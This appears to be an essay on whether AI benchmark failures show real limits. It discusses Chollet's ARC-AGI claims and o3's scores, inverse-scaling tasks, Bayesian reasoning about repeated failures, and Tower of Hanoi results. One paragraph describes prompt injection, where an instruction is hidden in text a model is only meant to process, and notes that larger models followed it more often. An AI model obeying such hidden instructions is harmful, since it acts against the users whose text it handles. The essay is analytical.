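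In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet* (2024), Chollet argued that language models store a vast number of small programs and retrieve the one that fits the prompt, and that making this store larger doesn't make the system any more intelligent. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a forum summary, notes that the host was pleased to find a sceptic who had committed to a clear standard instead of changing it later. The record seemed to support Chollet. On his ARC benchmark, GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% four years later.

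In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 unpublished tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and wrote that people would have to revise all their intuitions about what AI can do. He accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, which he had said earlier language models couldn't do.

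o3's 75.7% was a success despite some qualifications, and Chollet didn't try to dismiss it. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training. The higher score took 1,024 attempts per task and cost about $4,560 per task, by ARC Prize's later estimate, whereas a person would do one for about $5. A combination of much cheaper programs from a public competition had also reached 81% on another unpublished set, so a high score didn't necessarily require anything like o3.

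He did keep his claim about scale. He argued that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced this result, and that o3 succeeded because it worked differently. By his account, o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, perhaps as AlphaZero searches through moves, and another model judges which are promising. That would make o3 a new kind of system, so his claim about language models that only retrieve what they have stored would not apply to it.

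Chollet admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked, and people at OpenAI described it differently. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, wrote that o3's predecessor, o1, was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 took the same training further. A month later, DeepSeek published its method for R1, a similar model that writes a single chain of reasoning without tree search. R1 scored about 15% on ARC-AGI-1, three times GPT-4o's score. This suggests that a language model can improve a good deal on these tasks without the kind of search Chollet described, though 15% is far below o3's score.

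Whether o3 refuted Chollet depends on which of two claims he was making. If he meant that no language model could do well on tasks like these, then o3 refuted him, provided McAleese's description is right. If he meant that training larger models of the GPT-4 type wouldn't be enough, o3 is not a counterexample, because OpenAI had added a new kind of training.

Chollet had some grounds for the narrower reading. In the interview, months before o3, he had said that the better approaches to his benchmark relied on program search, so he didn't invent the distinction after o3 to defend his claim. But he also acknowledged that o3 wasn't quite the system he had imagined, because it writes its reasoning in ordinary language rather than as programs a computer can run and check. His claim in June 2024 would have been clearer if he had said whether a language model trained to reason at length counted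 as a language model.

### Three per cent, then over ninety

Chollet also expected o3 to score under 30% on the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. In May 2025, ARC Prize reported that o3 scored about 3%. By then OpenAI had released a different version of o3 from the one Chollet had tested, so this isn't an exact test of his forecast, but he seems to have been right that o3 would struggle.

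Someone could have cited that 3% as evidence that language models can't deal with real novelty, as people had done with GPT-4o's 5%. The other leading models did about as badly, so the failure wasn't peculiar to o3. But the best score passed 50% in December 2025 and 90% in 2026. The claim that language models can't do ARC-AGI-2 therefore lasted about a year, though it is still true that o3 scored 3%.

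Chollet used ARC-AGI-2 to argue that o3 wasn't AGI, and a failure is the right kind of evidence for that. By his standard, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The claim that a system meets this standard is universal, so one such task is enough to refute it. A high score on any single benchmark can't establish it, which is why ARC Prize keeps making new benchmarks, most recently ARC-AGI-3.

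### When larger models did worse

A trend looks like stronger evidence than a single failure. In 2022, researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They chose eleven winning tasks, and these results were awkward for supporters of the scaling hypothesis.

One of the tasks used multiple-choice questions containing "not". To see how a larger model could do worse, suppose each question has two options and a model that overlooks the "not" answers the opposite question.

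| Invented model | Knows the relevant fact | Notices the "not" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% (guessing) | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 90% | 80% | 74% |

The medium model gets fewer questions right than the small one because it has learned enough to answer the wrong question well, while the small one guesses. A researcher who tested only these two would see a clear decline and might expect a large model to do even worse.

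That forecast would have been wrong for several of the tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on all eleven eventually either rose or levelled off. One of the eleven was the reasoning task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend. In that task, the model has to decide whether a gambler made a sensible bet, and larger models had tended to judge the decision by its outcome.

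*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers' paper, describes the reversals as consistent with tasks that contain an easier, distracting question, or whose worked examples happen to suggest a wrong rule. It predicts a different pattern for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that the model is only supposed to process. Performance on that task improved with model size and then got worse. This makes sense if larger models are better at following instructions, including those they should ignore.

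These explanations are more useful for forecasting than the declining scores alone. If larger models do worse because they have learned to answer an easy question but not yet the hard one, we should expect scores to rise when they learn the hard one. If they do worse because of an ability that developers keep improving, scores may continue to fall until somebody trains against the failure.

### When a failure carries weight

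A failure is stronger evidence against an ability when a model with that ability would have been more likely to pass. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that it would pass a given test 60% of the time if it had the ability and never if it lacked it. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 29%, and five independent failures lower it to about 1%.

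But five attempts with the same prompt may all fail for the same reason. If a misleading prompt caused the first failure, it will probably cause the other four too, so the probability should stay close to 29%. Five different attempts give much stronger evidence than five repetitions. Researchers can vary the attempts by allowing more tokens, adding a worked example, changing the answer format, supplying the procedure, letting the model check its work, or training it on similar tasks.

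Changing the prompt can make a big difference. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply long numbers by treating them as polynomials, a method that labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Someone who had tested Flash only with the ordinary prompt would have underestimated it.

Who makes the attempt also matters. A critic who wants the model to fail may stop after the first prompt, whereas its developer has good reason to keep trying and can retrain it. Shojaee and colleagues had mostly outside access to the commercial models, so they could change the prompt but not the training. If a developer tried for months to get past eight disks and failed, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit.

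The Tower of Hanoi failure meets these standards reasonably well. It appeared in models from four companies and persisted when researchers supplied the procedure, divided up the answer or removed the randomness. That is good evidence that reasoning models in 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long procedures by themselves. It is much weaker evidence about later models, since all the leading models in early 2025 also failed on ARC-AGI-2. Even steady declines across several model sizes didn't continue on most of the prize tasks.

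To support "cannot", we need a reason why the next system will fail too. The best reason is a proof, like the one showing that six pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat, which holds however clever the model is. Without a proof, a critic can turn the failure into a prediction. In June 2025, for example, someone who believed in the fundamental barriers Apple described could have predicted that no model released before 2028 would list all 1,023 moves for ten disks correctly in nine attempts out of ten, without tools or outside checking. Each new model that failed would have slightly supported the prediction, and one that succeeded would have refuted it.
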